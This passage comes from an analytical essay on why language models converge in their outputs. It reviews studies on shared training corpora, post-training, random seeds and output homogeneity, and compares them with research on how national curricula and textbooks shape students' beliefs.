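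Ceron and colleagues avoid several of these problems by using 72 versions of each statement and sampling each version 30 times. Their negated and inverted statements also partly expose a model that agrees with everything. Four of the six wordings keep the original meaning and two reverse it, so if all six count equally, such a model would still appear to agree with each statement at a third of full strength.

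Even a stable answer may poorly predict how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the models' answers about their own values correlated at only 0.32 with their choices in dilemmas. The correlation for 47 people was 0.41, so people show this gap too.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) provides a valuable test that doesn't rely on questionnaires, measuring how positively models rate sentences about politicians. Models rated sentences about left-libertarian politicians more positively and those about right-authoritarian politicians more negatively. This broadly agrees with surveys such as *Large Means Left* (2025), which found a left-leaning bias on German election questions and no significant effect of the country where a model was made.

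The results for news summaries were more mixed. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models to write neutral summaries of about 1,000 reports from centrist outlets, then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. GPT's summaries were slightly closer to the left-leaning coverage than the other models' were, and Gemini's were closer to the right-leaning coverage. Models that give similar answers about policy can evidently still differ in how they summarize the news.

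## Whether shared datasets cause the likeness

Language models may agree because they learned from the same text, but they may also agree because they were trained and post-trained in similar ways and describe the same world. Bommasani and colleagues offer the most explicit version of the claim that shared components cause the likeness. Their component-sharing hypothesis predicts that sharing components will lead to more systemic failures, in which every system fails the same person. For example, every company's software might reject the same job applicant.

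### Measuring and testing joint failure

Inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance, so the raw rate of joint failure says little about sharing. Bommasani and colleagues divide it by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all systems fail the same person) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

Suppose two models each fail 20% of people. If their failures were independent, they would both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of people. If they actually both fail the same 10%, H is 10 / 4 = 2.5. A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as expected by chance, and 0 means there are none. The highest possible value depends on the models' failure rates. Two models that fail exactly the same 20% of people have an H of 5, and two that fail exactly the same 1% have an H of 100, so a very high value can involve very few people.

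H is also sensitive to differences in difficulty, like the null models in the leaderboard studies. Suppose again that two independent models get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of each. They fail together on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. Each model fails on 30% of the test, so H is 0.13/0.09, or about 1.4, even though the models are independent. A single value above 1 is therefore weak evidence that shared data has an effect. Comparing H between models that share data and models that don't is more informative, because the same people are hard cases for both groups.

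Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison on three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. One contains 1,000 German credit contracts, and another United States Census survey data on 3.6 million people. Each model in a group had its own task. For the Census data, one predicted whether a person had a job, another whether they had health insurance, and the third their income relative to the poverty line. All the models in a group learned from the same sample of people in the "fixed" version of the experiment, and from separate samples of the same size in the "disjoint" version. The researchers tried four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each sample size.

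Models trained on a shared sample generally had a higher H than models trained on separate samples. Their error rates were almost the same, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In the Census data, homogeneity was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it too. In some cases, though, separate samples produced as much joint failure as a shared one, or more. Few people are failed by every model, so a handful of cases can change H considerably.

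The gap between the two versions closed as the samples grew. Bommasani and colleagues expected this, since two large samples from one population contain nearly the same information. This is also the main reason the experiment is weak evidence about language models. Both versions used the same population and differed only in whether the models were trained on the same sample. A sample's chance features matter when it contains a few hundred contracts, but much less when it contains trillions of tokens. The concern about web corpora is mostly that crawlers and filters determine the population itself, which the experiment kept constant. If its result applied to language models, two developers who each trained on a different half of FineWeb would get models about as alike as two who both used all of it.

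The models were also much simpler than language models. They predicted one label from a short list of facts about a person, and they had no later stage of training. A language model learns from text on a wide range of subjects and then has to generalize to requests that don't match any of it.

A second set of experiments, with mixed results, used pretrained models and so came somewhat closer to the case of language models. In one test, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to tell from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some of the models were adapted from CLIP, an image model pretrained on a large collection from the web, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The models without CLIP had the highest H, contrary to the hypothesis that the CLIP models would fail together more often because they share an additional component. The researchers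 suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, a large shared corpus can reduce some shared mistakes, at least when developers would otherwise have shared a smaller one.

The tests on text used adaptations of RoBERTa, an early language model. Joint failure was highest when the researchers left all of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, which fits the hypothesis. However, a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged produced about as much joint failure as one that retrained all of them, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of how alike two models will be. The four text datasets had no people in common, so these tests compared groups by gender rather than individuals.

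### Rival explanations

At least five other things could make language models alike, and each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A shared corpus | Models with the same corpus agree more than models with different corpora, even after the same post-training |
| The same web behind different corpora | Replacing one web corpus with another changes little, but replacing it with books, archives and PDFs changes a lot |
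| The same training objective | Models learn in the same order and make the same kinds of mistakes, whatever text they learn from |
| Similar post-training | Base models differ, and their assistants agree |
| Text written by other models | Models resemble the model whose text they learned from, and models with older corpora are less alike |
| A common world | Agreement is high where a question has an obvious answer, and people agree on it too |

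Several of these causes could operate together. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons for the models' shared forecasting errors, but doesn't try to separate them. Different causes can also produce the same pattern. If two base models already agree, post-training can't be the only cause, but the agreement could still come from a shared corpus, separate corpora drawn from the same web, or the same training objective.

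Models sometimes agree because the answer is obvious. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), Claude Haiku, DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast made decisions in nine financial, medical and academic scenarios, such as a request for a late exam. Pairs of these models agreed 99.7% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to their applying the same rules. Competent clerks would also reach the same decision if a rule settled the case. Obviousness is a much less convincing explanation when models agree on a wrong answer, unless that answer would also tempt a person who had never seen the models' training data.

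The format of a test can also lead models to make the same errors, regardless of what they read about the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as we would expect if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It also depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, though a weaker pattern remained without it.

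Some evidence supports the explanation that different corpora reflect the same web. The models Ceron and colleagues studied had no major web corpus in common, and most still leaned the same way politically. But differences between web corpora do affect models, since a classifier given text from a base model could usually identify which of three corpora the model was trained on. The choice of corpus could therefore affect a model's style and subject matter but have little effect on its broad political leaning.

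Text written by other models is harder to assess as a cause. It accounts for some similarities between particular models, and may explain why a classifier could not reliably distinguish DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's. It can't explain everything that models have in common, because EleutherAI finished The Pile almost two years before ChatGPT's release. A model trained only on The Pile and post-trained on human-written examples would have learned nothing from a modern assistant. Researchers could compare such a model with current ones, although its training data would also lack several years of ordinary web pages.

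### What base models already prefer

If post-training caused most of the likeness, base models should be more varied than assistants. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models begin to lose variety before post-training, and that post-training reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining.

They first gave four models the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each request after every step of post-training. Two were versions of Olmo 3, and two were versions of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute made from Meta's Llama 3.1. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and was 0.81 to 0.84 after the last step. Largely the same requests got the most repetitive answers from one step to the next.

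These figures measure how much each model repeats itself, and two repetitive models can still repeat different things. The rise is also less uniform than the paper suggests. The smaller Tülu model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.81, mostly during preference tuning. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. If the scores are comparable, the smaller Tülu model's answers were hardly repetitive after fine-tuning, and preference tuning caused most of the narrowing.

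To find out what fine-tuning itself adds, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 ordinary instructions and answers, plus 30 requests for metaphors. They later tested the model on metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. None of the 30 examples mentioned these topics or used the comparisons the researchers were watching for. For most topics, the fine-tuned model still used one comparison clearly more often than any other. It usually compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. The fine-tuning examples could have taught it the form of a metaphor but not these pairings.

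The researchers then added one metaphor about each test topic to the fine-tuning data. When they added the metaphor the model already used most often, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic, compared with only 1% to 12% when they added the model's sixth most common metaphor. One set compared each topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", and the model did not adopt any of these metaphors after training on them once.

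Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their results show that whether it can introduce convergence depends on the amount of data. When they repeated the food metaphor for time, the model learned it from five to seven copies, under 1% of a training set of about 1,000 examples. A developer's post-training data can contain millions of examples, thousands of which may express the same preference.

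Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models directly. When they asked a model to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers varied widely. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that text, as an assistant might, most answers converged on a few comparisons.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
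| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

This is good evidence that a base model can have strong preferences, but only partial evidence that base models share them. Their favorite comparisons match for doubt and language, and are closely related for hope. If Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were each asked for one metaphor for time, both would give a thief in about 65% of cases (0.85 × 0.76). Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 would give the same comparison in at most 24% of cases, even though each model is very repetitive.

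Fortier and colleagues report, from a preliminary analysis, that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining corpus doesn't by itself predict whether models converge on it. This counts against the simplest version of the canon argument, in which models repeat whatever they have read most often. But the researchers did not study the corpora in detail, so the training pages could still explain the choice less directly. For example, a comparison might be rare overall but common on pages that explain what a metaphor is.

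The prompt also affects which metaphors a model produces. Given three well-known metaphors as examples, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 82% of answers. Given three coherent but less conventional examples, it did so in 27%, and most of the other answers used a wide range of comparisons. When the examples were about nature, the model more often compared time to seeds, mist and fog. A base model therefore seems to have several sets of tendencies, and a prompt that sounds like a typical assistant's reply brings out the conventional ones.

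### How post-training can make different models agree

Olmo 3's metaphors for time changed after post-training. The 7-billion-parameter base model tended to compare time to a thief. Fortier and colleagues print sample answers from every later stage of this model and of the larger version, and all of them compare time to a river. So do the samples from the two Tülu models. There is only one sample per stage, but the pattern fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the river metaphor dominates in assistants generally.

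In this case, two base models with different favorites became assistants with the same favorite. Post-training may have taught Olmo 3 to prefer the river, or the base model may have had both associations and the different wording of the request brought out the river one. Either way, the base models' favorites would not have predicted that the assistants would agree.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, provide clearer evidence that post-training narrows what a model writes. They define generative monoculture as a state in which a model's answers are less varied than the human text available for the same task. Let P_src be the distribution of the human text, P_gen the distribution of the model's answers, and h a feature such as whether a review is positive. The condition is then

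Dispersion(h(x) for x from P_gen) < Dispersion(h(x) for x from P_src),

where dispersion can be any suitable measure of variety, such as entropy.

Wu and colleagues compared ten human reviews of each of 742 books, taken from Goodreads, with up to ten reviews by each model. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the marks for each book. An average above 0.95 means every review of the book was positive.

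| Source of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (after training on human preferences) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

This measure overstates the difference for individual reviews. If every book had the same chance of a positive review, the first four figures would correspond to about 70%, 75%, 92% and 98% positive reviews. The order is still clear. The three Llama 2 models have the same pretraining, so the large jump from the base model to the other two must come from what developers did afterward. Asking the chat model to write as a particular person reduced its share from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure.

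Wu and colleagues could not see the models' actual training data. Goodreads reviews were probably part of it, but a model may also have learned from publishers' blurbs, which are always positive. Even so, the base model was close to the Goodreads figure. The study suggests that pretraining produced a model with roughly the variety of its sources, and that later training removed most of that variety.

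Less variety is sometimes desirable. In a second task, Wu and colleagues compared solutions to 100 easy programming problems by people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' programs were more alike in structure and used fewer algorithms than people's, but were more than twice as likely to be correct. Developers want correct answers, so they will tend to accept this kind of similarity, whatever data they train their models on.

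Wu and colleagues attribute narrow output to post-training, while Fortier and colleagues attribute it to pretraining. Their observations conflict less than their conclusions. In both studies, a base model with a plain prompt produced varied text. Fortier and colleagues then found that a prompt in the style of an assistant could make the text narrow. Wu and colleagues did not test this with book reviews. The preference for a positive tone may also have a different origin from the preference for calling time a river. People who rate chatbot answers probably like a friendly tone, but it is hard to see why they would care whether an answer calls time a river or a thief.

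The mathematics of post-training shows how it can make models agree even if their corpora gave them opposite preferences. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, and let β be larger when the penalty is weaker. In theory, the best-scoring model gives each answer a probability proportional to

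(starting probability of y) × exp(β · r(y)).

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reward for A is one unit higher. One base model chooses A 30% of the time, and another, trained on a different corpus, chooses it 70% of the time, so they give the same answer 42% of the time. After training on the reward with β = 1, the first model chooses A 54% of the time. With β = 5, the first model chooses A 98% of the time and the second more than 99%, so they agree about 98% of the time despite their different corpora.

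Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, observed this in GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. For each of six pairs of cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, they trained two copies of each model, one toward each value. They trained the copies on everyday decisions in which the two values favor different answers.

After supervised fine-tuning on a small part of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. This held for both sides of all six pairs, even when a model had initially leaned the other way. The models also favored the trained side on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and when answering in their own words. Stronger training made the models worse at arguing for the other side when asked to.

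Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, which they say does not represent how companies train assistants. Their experiment shows that consistent post-training can overcome a model's leanings from pretraining, but not how consistent real post-training is across companies. If several companies reward the same qualities, such as caution and a friendly tone, we would expect their models to give similar answers to questions where those qualities matter. On other questions, the leanings from pretraining might remain.

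An experiment on cognitive biases, such as a tendency to be swayed by the wording of a choice, supports a larger role for pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tunes each of two pretrained models on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. It repeats this with three random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of training) and measures 32 biases. The more likely source of the biases is whichever the most similar models share, the pretrained model or the instruction dataset. The paper concludes that pretraining creates the biases and fine-tuning modifies them.

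This design separates the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. The two pretrained models are different systems, so any difference between them could come from their text, their architecture or how their developers trained them.

### Changing only the seed

Two training runs with the same corpus and design but different random seeds produce different models, because developers set the parameters to random values before training and usually shuffle the data. We need to know how alike these models are before we can judge how much different corpora separate models. Their agreement is a practical upper limit, since models with different corpora are unlikely to agree more than two runs on the same corpus.

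Even models trained on the same data don't agree on every item, and they agree less on unusual cases. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) reports results for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Two BERT models with the same pretraining but different random seeds for fine-tuning gave different predictions for 8% of test items, although their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. Changing the pretraining seed too changed about another 2%. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that reruns of BERT agreed on more than 90% of items in most standard tests. A harder test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, includes examples that simple shortcuts get wrong, such as answering "yes" because both sentences use the same words. On those examples, agreement was 88% for models with the same pretraining seed and 82% for models with different ones.

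Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied models that work more like current ones. They used five reruns of each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on The Pile. If two reruns give the next token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), their divergence is

KL = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)),

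which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart.

At first the reruns became more alike, as they all learned which words are common overall. They then diverged sharply as each began to use the context in its own way, even though every model's predictions kept improving. In the last and longest phase they slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, and the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

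By the end of training, reruns agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were further apart than when training began. This matters for the canon argument because shared misconceptions usually concern names, facts and technical terms. A shared corpus seems to make small models agree on grammar first, and on rare subjects last or not at all. But the trend with size matches the theoretical expectation that models become more alike as they fit the same corpus better, and today's assistants are far larger than these models.

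Architecture seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models, using six random seeds for each of three quite different architectures. All were trained on OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText, the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. After the first 80 training steps, the probabilities that any two models gave to a large set of words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared an architecture.

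Models can differ greatly and still have a high correlation, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out. Two models whose predictions depended only on how common each word is, but which favored common words to different degrees, would have a correlation near 1. The 0.93 correlation is therefore partly due to all the models having learned which words are common in English.

Michaelov and colleagues also compared models trained on OpenWebText with models trained on The Pile. In both groups, the models' predictions first matched the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Together with a word's similarity in meaning to its context, these frequencies explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. This supports the idea that the training objective makes models learn in the same way. However, the researchers counted the sequences in each model's own corpus.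 Two models can go through the same phases while learning different frequencies, so the shared phases don't show that they end up with the same facts or opinions.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the tokens of 850 documents, and suggests that even unrelated models have much in common internally. In most language models, attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction.

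| What the two models share | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One is the post-trained version of the other | 0.97 |
| Same family and data, different sizes | 0.89 |
| Same corpus and size, different seeds (Pythia) | 0.82 |
| Same architecture, different developers | 0.79 |
| Different developers, data and tokenizers | 0.76 |

Models from different developers with different data are only slightly less alike than models that also share an architecture, and the difference is smaller than the variation within either group. The Pythia figure comes from a slightly different measurement and is not directly comparable, but if it is even roughly right, models with little in common are nearly as similar as reruns on one corpus. The structure of English and the task of predicting tokens would then account for most of this similarity. Models can attend to the same words and still give different answers,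 so we can't assume that these factors also explain similar opinions or errors.

### Changing only the corpus

Controlled experiments show that different corpora can produce models with different abilities. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models on either the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a mixture of speech to children, other dialogue and simple text. They used the same number of words from each corpus, either 10 million or 37 million, kept the model designs and training methods the same, and repeated every run with a second seed.

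In all 20 matched comparisons, models trained on the mixture were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But in 18 of them, models trained on the encyclopedia were better at keeping track of objects in a description, for example what each box contains after several moves.

These corpora are much smaller than any web corpus, and they differ more from each other than FineWeb does from DCLM-Baseline. Vaira and colleagues also built a separate token vocabulary for each corpus, so the text was not quite the only difference between the models. The experiments with 3.4-billion-parameter models trained on C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu were more realistic in scale and showed a similar pattern, with different corpora giving the best scores on different benchmarks.

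If different corpora make models good at different things, the same corpus plausibly makes them good and bad at the same things. But average scores can't confirm this. Suppose two models with different corpora both score 60% on a test of 100 questions. They may have failed the same 40 questions, or they may share only 16 failures, as we would expect if their failures were independent and the questions equally hard. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare answers to individual questions.

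The models for such a comparison already exist. *DataDecide* (2025) is a collection of models from the Allen Institute, trained on 25 corpora that include Dolma, DCLM, RefinedWeb, C4, FineWeb and variations on them. It has models of 14 sizes for each corpus, with up to one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. It also includes several seeds, so researchers can compare the effect of changing the corpus with the effect of changing only the seed.

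The institute made DataDecide to find out whether small models can be used to predict the best corpus for larger ones, so it compared average scores on ten tasks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares reruns of these models item by item, but the items are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and the reruns differ in seed rather than corpus. No published study seems to have used DataDecide to test whether models trained on the same corpus make the same mistakes.

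### The decisive experiment

To settle the question, an experiment would need to vary the corpus and the post-training separately. Researchers would pretrain models of the same design on two corpora, with several seeds for each, and then post-train copies of every base model in two different ways. They would ask all the resulting assistants the same questions and count how often each pair gave the same answer, or the same wrong answer. The following figures are invented to show how to read the results.

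| | Same post-training | Different post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, new seed | 80% | 65% |
| Different corpora | 72% | 60% |

Agreement between reruns is 80%, which is the ceiling. Changing the corpus lowers agreement by 8 points if the post-training is the same and by 5 if it is different, an average of 6.5. Changing the post-training lowers agreement by 15 points if the corpus is the same and by 12 if it is different, an average of 13.5. In this example, post-training would matter about twice as much as the corpus.

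The remaining 60% is agreement between models that share neither. Part of it would come from chance and from questions with obvious answers. The rest could come from the training objective or from the same web behind both corpora. To separate those two, researchers would need a series of corpora that are progressively less related:

- two separate halves of FineWeb, with the same source and filters but different pages;
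- FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, with the same source but different filters;
- FineWeb and Common Corpus, with mostly different sources.

If agreement fell at the first step, the exact pages would matter, but the results of Bommasani and colleagues suggest that with so much text the drop would be small. If it fell at the second, the filtering recipes would cause part of the likeness. If it fell only at the last step, the web as a whole would matter more than any particular dataset.

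With two corpora, three seeds and two kinds of post-training, the basic version needs six pretraining runs and produces 12 assistants, or 66 pairs. In six of these pairs, both assistants would come from the same base model. Researchers should analyze those pairs separately, because models with the same starting parameters will be more alike than models that only share a corpus. Each assistant should also have its own post-training seed. Otherwise, shared randomness in post-training would raise the agreement between models given the same kind of post-training.

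The questions put to the models should include exam questions, policy statements and open-ended requests, since the causes of likeness may differ between them. Researchers should rotate the answer options to cancel out any shared preference for a particular letter. They also have to adjust for the models' accuracy and the questions' difficulty, because a better corpus could make models agree more just by making them right more often. This adjustment is especially important because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share more errors, even when they come from different companies.

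No published study found so far has run the full experiment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* comes closest, but it swaps whole pretrained models instead of corpora. DataDecide has the necessary corpora and seeds, and a research group could add the post-training at modest cost because the models are small.

The models' small size would also limit what the result could show. A model with one billion parameters guesses on many exam questions, and those guesses reveal little about its corpus. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that reruns of larger models would agree more, and the effect of the corpus could also change with size. A negative result in small models would therefore not rule out a strong effect in the assistants that people use. A positive result would be more informative, especially if the effect grew steadily across DataDecide's 14 model sizes.

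## How far the comparison with a national curriculum holds

Nobody has run the full experiment on language models, but economists have studied a similar change in schools. When a government replaces a textbook, pupils a year apart in age read different material, but their lives are otherwise mostly the same. Studies of these reforms show roughly how much prescribed reading changes beliefs, and they help show where shared corpora resemble a national curriculum and where they don't.

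### What a curriculum fixes

A standardized national curriculum sets what pupils study, in what order and for how many hours. Examinations usually test the same content, and a public authority can revise the curriculum and require schools to follow it.

China's high-school politics course is a clear case of a national curriculum. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how in 2004 the State Council, the country's chief administrative authority, set out its aims for young people's ideological education. The Ministry of Education issued a framework for the subject, and a committee wrote textbooks that every province except Shanghai used. The committee's chair called this "an act at the state level" rather than the academic work of an individual. The outline for the gaokao, the college entrance exam, changed to match the new books.

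What teachers teach can differ from the written curriculum, and pupils retain only part of what they hear. Along with new textbooks, the Chinese government wanted more class discussion and less memorization, but students who had used the textbooks reported no significant difference in how their teachers taught. The United States has no national curriculum, though its states publish standards for what pupils should know in each grade. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, points out that American science lessons also depend on local curricula, the choice of textbooks, the tests, and teachers' knowledge and ideology.

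A published corpus is like a written curriculum, the tokens a developer trains on are like the lessons, and what the model can use afterward is like what pupils retain. The corpus and the training tokens match more closely than a curriculum and its lessons do, because no teacher stands between the text and the model, although a developer may use only part of a corpus or repeat some of it. As in a school, there is still a gap between what is taught and what is retained. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, small models trained on the same text disagreed about rare words.

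### How much a new textbook changes beliefs

China introduced its new high-school curriculum province by province between 2004 and 2010, starting in each province with pupils entering high school. Pupils a year ahead kept the old books and took an exam based on them. In 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had started high school in four different years. When the researchers showed them textbook covers, about 94% picked the politics book their province should have been using.

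The researchers estimated the effect of the new books with the model

answer = entry-year effect + province effect + β · N + chance,

where N is 1 for students who had the new textbooks and 0 for the others. Suppose average trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.4 between two entry years in a province that switched, and from 3.0 to 3.1 in a province that didn't. The general trend accounts for 0.1 of the rise, so β is 0.3.

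Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more skeptical of free markets, all as the government intended. These effects were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. They appeared with the first year group to use the new books, with almost no sign of an earlier trend.

Other attitudes did not change as planned. Students' national identity, views on ethnic minorities and political activity did not change significantly. Support for environmental protection fell slightly, though this could be due to chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw a conflict between environmental protection and economic growth, and that the textbooks didn't emphasize the subject much.

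Students might have changed only what they thought it acceptable to say, but their answers about trust covered the full range, and their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organizations stayed the same. The researchers also gave a paper version of the survey to 347 students who had not answered online. The effects went in the same direction as in the online survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions. If the groups were unrelated, chance would produce at least that many matches about one time in five, so this is only weak confirmation.

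The *persuasion rate* makes it easier to compare such studies. It is

(effect of the curriculum) / (share of people who would not have held the view without it).

The median rate across the Chinese survey questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, the researchers' summary of the project, gives a figure of around 20%, which seems too high for a typical result. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate of 3% to 8% for Fox News.

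### Stronger, weaker and contrary results

Arold found larger effects in the United States. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded the coverage of evolution in their science standards and 15 reduced it. Pupils whose state standards covered evolution more fully answered more questions about it correctly at the end of high school, and more of them accepted evolution as adults. In the magazine *Education Next*, Arold (2022) puts the difference in acceptance between comprehensive coverage and none at 33 percentage points, or 57% of the average. This implies that about 58% of the sample accepted evolution. Dividing 33 by the remaining 42% gives a persuasion rate of about 79%.

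That figure compares the two extremes of coverage, and most reforms changed coverage by less. As in China, the new content changed views on the subject it covered but little else. It had no detectable effect on religious belief, political attitudes or knowledge of other science.

Two reforms in Taiwan had less consistent results. In 1997, new junior-high textbooks began to treat Taiwan's history separately from China's and gave it 116 pages instead of 16. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, compared people born just before and just after the cutoff date for the new books. At around age 20, 61% of those who had used the old books called themselves only Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both. The new books raised this share by 18 points out of a possible 39, a persuasion rate of 46%. The effect appeared only among pupils on the academic track, who generally put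 more effort into studying textbooks. The new books had little effect on views about independence, and by around age 30 readers of the old books had caught up.

Hong and Lyu, in *Not Always a Panacea*, studied a similar 2006 reform of Taiwan's senior-high history course. The government wanted to strengthen Taiwanese identity, but pupils who took the new course reported stronger Taiwanese and Chinese identities than they otherwise would have. They also consumed more media about both places, so the course may have made them curious about questions of identity in general. Hong and Lyu add that Chen and colleagues' estimate changes sign if the comparison uses the range of birth dates that a standard method recommends. Hong and Lyu's own evidence is also limited, since a typical survey in Taiwan includes only about 35 people from each school year.

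Overall, textbooks can change beliefs, at least about the subjects they cover. This gives some support to the idea that what a language model reads affects its stances. But pupils can react to a textbook by looking for other information, whereas a model in pretraining can't choose what it reads next, so a backlash like the one in Taiwan has no obvious counterpart.

These studies also measure averages, while the claim of a common canon is about likeness. A textbook could shift every pupil's opinion by the same amount and leave pupils as different from one another as before. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations means that a random student with the new books would score higher than one with the old books about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the books had no effect. In the Chinese survey, even students who had read the same textbooks gave answers ranging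 from complete distrust to complete trust.

Nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in English leaned toward the same values. A shared curriculum evidently doesn't produce that much agreement in people. Either shared text affects models more strongly than it affects pupils, or something other than the text makes the models agree.

### National curricula that resemble each other

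Countries have adopted similar curricula without any world ministry of education. Benavot and Kamens (1989), in *The curricular content of primary education in developing countries*, studied official primary-school policies in the 1980s and, to a lesser extent, the 1960s, and found surprisingly little variation between countries or regions. Almost all the education systems emphasized the same core subjects, which together took up 70% of teaching time: language (35%), mathematics (18%), social science (9%) and science (8%).

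Sociologists usually explain such similarity by imitation. Governments that want a modern school system copy the subjects taught in existing ones, so ministries with full authority over their own schools still set much the same timetable.

The spread of filtering recipes is more like education ministries copying from one another than like a single national curriculum. Each developer has full control over its own model's training data, and many copy thresholds and sources that have worked for others. Developers also choose the proportion of tokens from each source, which is the nearest equivalent to teaching hours.

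The parallel is limited because two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have learned from the same pages, while two countries that both spend 35% of school time on language may teach different languages from different books. Official timetables describe policy and don't establish that pupils in different countries learned similar things, just as similar filters don't prove that two models will give similar answers.

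### Feature by feature

| Feature | National curriculum | Shared corpora | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public authority | Corpus makers, and each developer who chooses a corpus | No |
| Compulsion | Schools have to follow it | Developers can choose other text | No |
| Share of what the learner takes in | Limited, because pupils also learn outside school | Most of the pretraining text in many open models | Shared text covers more in these models; unknown for closed ones |
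| Order | Set by grade and subject | Usually shuffled within a stage of training | Only between stages |
| Examination | Tests the prescribed content | Benchmarks help developers choose the content | Yes, but the influence runs the other way |
| Revision | Reaches new pupils | Reaches new models | Yes |
| Later training | Further education, work and media | Post-training | Unknown |

The first two differences are the clearest. Compulsion mattered in Arold's study, where changes in state standards had no effect on pupils in private schools, which didn't have to follow them. Shared corpora have spread even though developers aren't required to use them. Cost seems to have much of the same effect as compulsion on small developers, but rich companies can more easily use other data.

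A shared corpus can make up a larger share of what a model learns from than any curriculum does for a pupil. A pupil who spends six hours a day at school for 190 days a year is there for 1,140 hours, about a fifth of her waking time. Family, friends and the internet fill much of the rest, and politics is only one of many school subjects. Web text from two families of corpora made up most of SmolLM3's training data, and a base model learns from nothing outside its training data.

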